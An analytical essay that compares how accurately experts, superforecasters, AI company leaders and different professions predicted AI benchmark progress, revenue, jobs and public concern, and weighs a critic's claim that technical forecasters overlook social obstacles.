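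| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but still thought each outcome less likely than not.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. For 2024, the median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram and the median superforecaster $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters 320,000, but the actual amount was about 10,000. So the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. One would expect this pattern if optimists tend to become specialists.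 Both climate technologies already worked, but the industry fell short in building cheap plants in large numbers, which depends on customers, subsidies and finance as well as engineering.

Across all 38 questions the institute could score, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The most accurate forecasters did not share a view of long-term risks, so a good record of predicting next year's test scores is weak evidence that someone is right about AGI.

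### Predictions of what people will do with AI

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* allows a more direct test of Klee's charge, because it analyses a survey in which the same 421 people predicted both AI's abilities and the public's response in 2025. Most of them heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They shared much of the outlook that Klee criticises, although they were not a sample of developers.

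| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual rate of sales at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
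| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted test scores much more accurately than sales or public concern. That fits the idea that technical people pay most attention to what their training measures, though there was also more data on test scores to extrapolate from. But the direction of the errors contradicts Klee, who expected technical people to overlook public opposition. These forecasters predicted about three times as much public concern as there was, and only about half of the actual sales.

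Forecasters underestimated sales partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. It put combined sales at $4.7 billion a year, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected sales to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, far below the outcome. The question about public concern was crude, since a voter can dislike AI and still think inflation is the country's biggest problem. One year is also too short to show whether technical people can foresee a backlash that takes a decade to develop.

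The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, though revenue may be an exception. Customers were paying for AI sooner than either group expected, even if it had not yet changed how they worked.

Well-known developers have made their own checkable predictions, some about AI's abilities and others about its use:

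| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legg, 2011: a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | Open |
| Elon Musk, December 2024: AI would increasingly likely surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Wrong; newer models still scored below 1% on ARC Prize's games in 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025: AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
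| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: people should stop training radiologists | Wrong so far; the Mayo Clinic employs 55% more of them |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | Open; studies find at most a narrow effect on young workers |
| Anthropic's purchases of compute before April 2026 | Too small; demand exceeded capacity |
| OpenAI's sales projections for late 2026 | Nearly 20% too high |

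These cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often developers' predictions are right, but they show that developers don't always overestimate demand. Hinton expected hospitals to replace radiologists sooner than was realistic, and OpenAI overestimated its sales, but Anthropic prepared for too few customers.

Hinton's mistake comes closest to what Klee had in mind. Hinton was largely right about AI's ability to read scans, but wrong about what hospitals would do with it. People who know the technology well may find it easier to picture a machine doing the central task than to picture everything around it.

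### Company leaders, experts and professions

If technical training distorted judgement, computer scientists should forecast AI progress differently from economists. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in the first three waves of its LEAP panel in 2025. It compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy experts, two groups at a time, on every question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

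The questions covered jobs and everyday use as well as test scores, so economists apparently did not see obstacles that computer scientists had missed. However, panelists within each profession disagreed so widely that moderate differences between professions could have gone undetected. Professional training may also matter more for distant, extreme scenarios. In Karger and colleagues' scenario of rapid AI progress, for example, AI experts expected much faster economic growth than economists did.

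The larger gap was between the panel and the heads of AI companies. Amodei thought AI could raise unemployment to at least 10% within five years. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% implied by the existing trend. Musk replied "Your estimates are about right" to someone who had predicted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

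Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the similarity between the professions is weak evidence about employees of the leading companies. It suggests that selection, incentives or inside knowledge are more likely than a technical education to explain what makes company leaders different.

So far the leaders have predicted AI's progress in mathematics more accurately than the experts. Only 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. In November 2026, AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

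None of this confirms the leaders' predictions about jobs. Their reputation also benefits because people mostly quote leaders whose companies succeeded, and no longer ask for forecasts from founders who were just as confident about a technology that failed.

### Inside knowledge, motives and outsiders' biases

Developers can reply that they have seen systems the public has not. This was an advantage in 2026, when Anthropic had much better information than outsiders about how much AI was speeding up its research. But developers cannot learn from an unreleased model how Congress will vote or whether a town will accept a data centre.

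Personal experience can also mislead. In a randomised trial by METR in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Current models are far better, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. But it shows that even people who don't need to impress investors can badly overrate a tool they use every day.

Some also reply, correctly, that a motive does not refute an argument. But a motive does make a bare assertion less informative. As an illustration with hypothetical numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near. If a company founder would say AGI is near 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, hearing the founder say it should raise the 30% to about 39%. If a person with nothing to gain would say it 90% of the time when it is true but only 20% of the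 time when it is false, the same statement should raise the 30% to about 66%.

This discount applies only to claims taken on trust. A computer-checked proof is equally valid whoever funded it. AI Impacts likewise limits its argument to forecasts based on personal judgement, and excludes those based on explicit methods that others can verify.

Outsiders have motives too. Universities and think tanks gain influence when a new technology seems important and dangerous, because governments then want their advice. Many academic researchers remember earlier collapses in AI funding, and may have predicted late dates for AGI partly to avoid being associated with hype. Superforecasters had no obvious financial reason to underestimate AI progress, but in the 2022 tournament they underestimated it by more than the experts did.

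By 2026 it was also hard to accuse developers of ignoring politics, since many were asking for limits on their own industry. In September, Hassabis was among those who backed a slowdown, and a month later he predicted AGI within two to three years. He may have expected any slowdown to be short, or he may have meant that AGI would arrive by then if nobody slowed it down.

### How far to discount a technical forecast

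Most recent forecasts of AI test scores were about right or too low, so the records do not support a general claim that people close to AI exaggerate what it will be able to do. Nor do they show that technical people always expect too little opposition. But being right about test scores has not made them reliable about sales, jobs or public opinion. Klee's criticism still applies in one respect, because many of them publish dates for AGI without saying whether they have allowed for a ban, a slowdown or a loss of funding. It is safest to assume that such a date depends on none of these happening, unless the forecaster says otherwise.

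Klee's own correction was much too large. An employee of the FTX Foundation pointed out under his essay that cutting Beckstead's 20% to 2% requires two things to be almost certain. A serious accident or a military takeover of AI must be about 95% likely to come before AGI, and it must then be about 95% likely to delay AGI past 2043:

20% × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 2%

Klee accepted this reading and assumed that Beckstead's figure did not account for such events. Beckstead had blended several intuitive estimates, so even he may not have known whether his figure accounted for them. If it did, Klee counted the same risk twice.

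The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of widely reported accident that Klee predicted, so his first 95% now looks reasonable. His second 95% looks far too high, because OpenAI released a more capable model six weeks later. If such an accident has a 30% chance of delaying AGI past 2043, Beckstead's 20% falls only to 14%.
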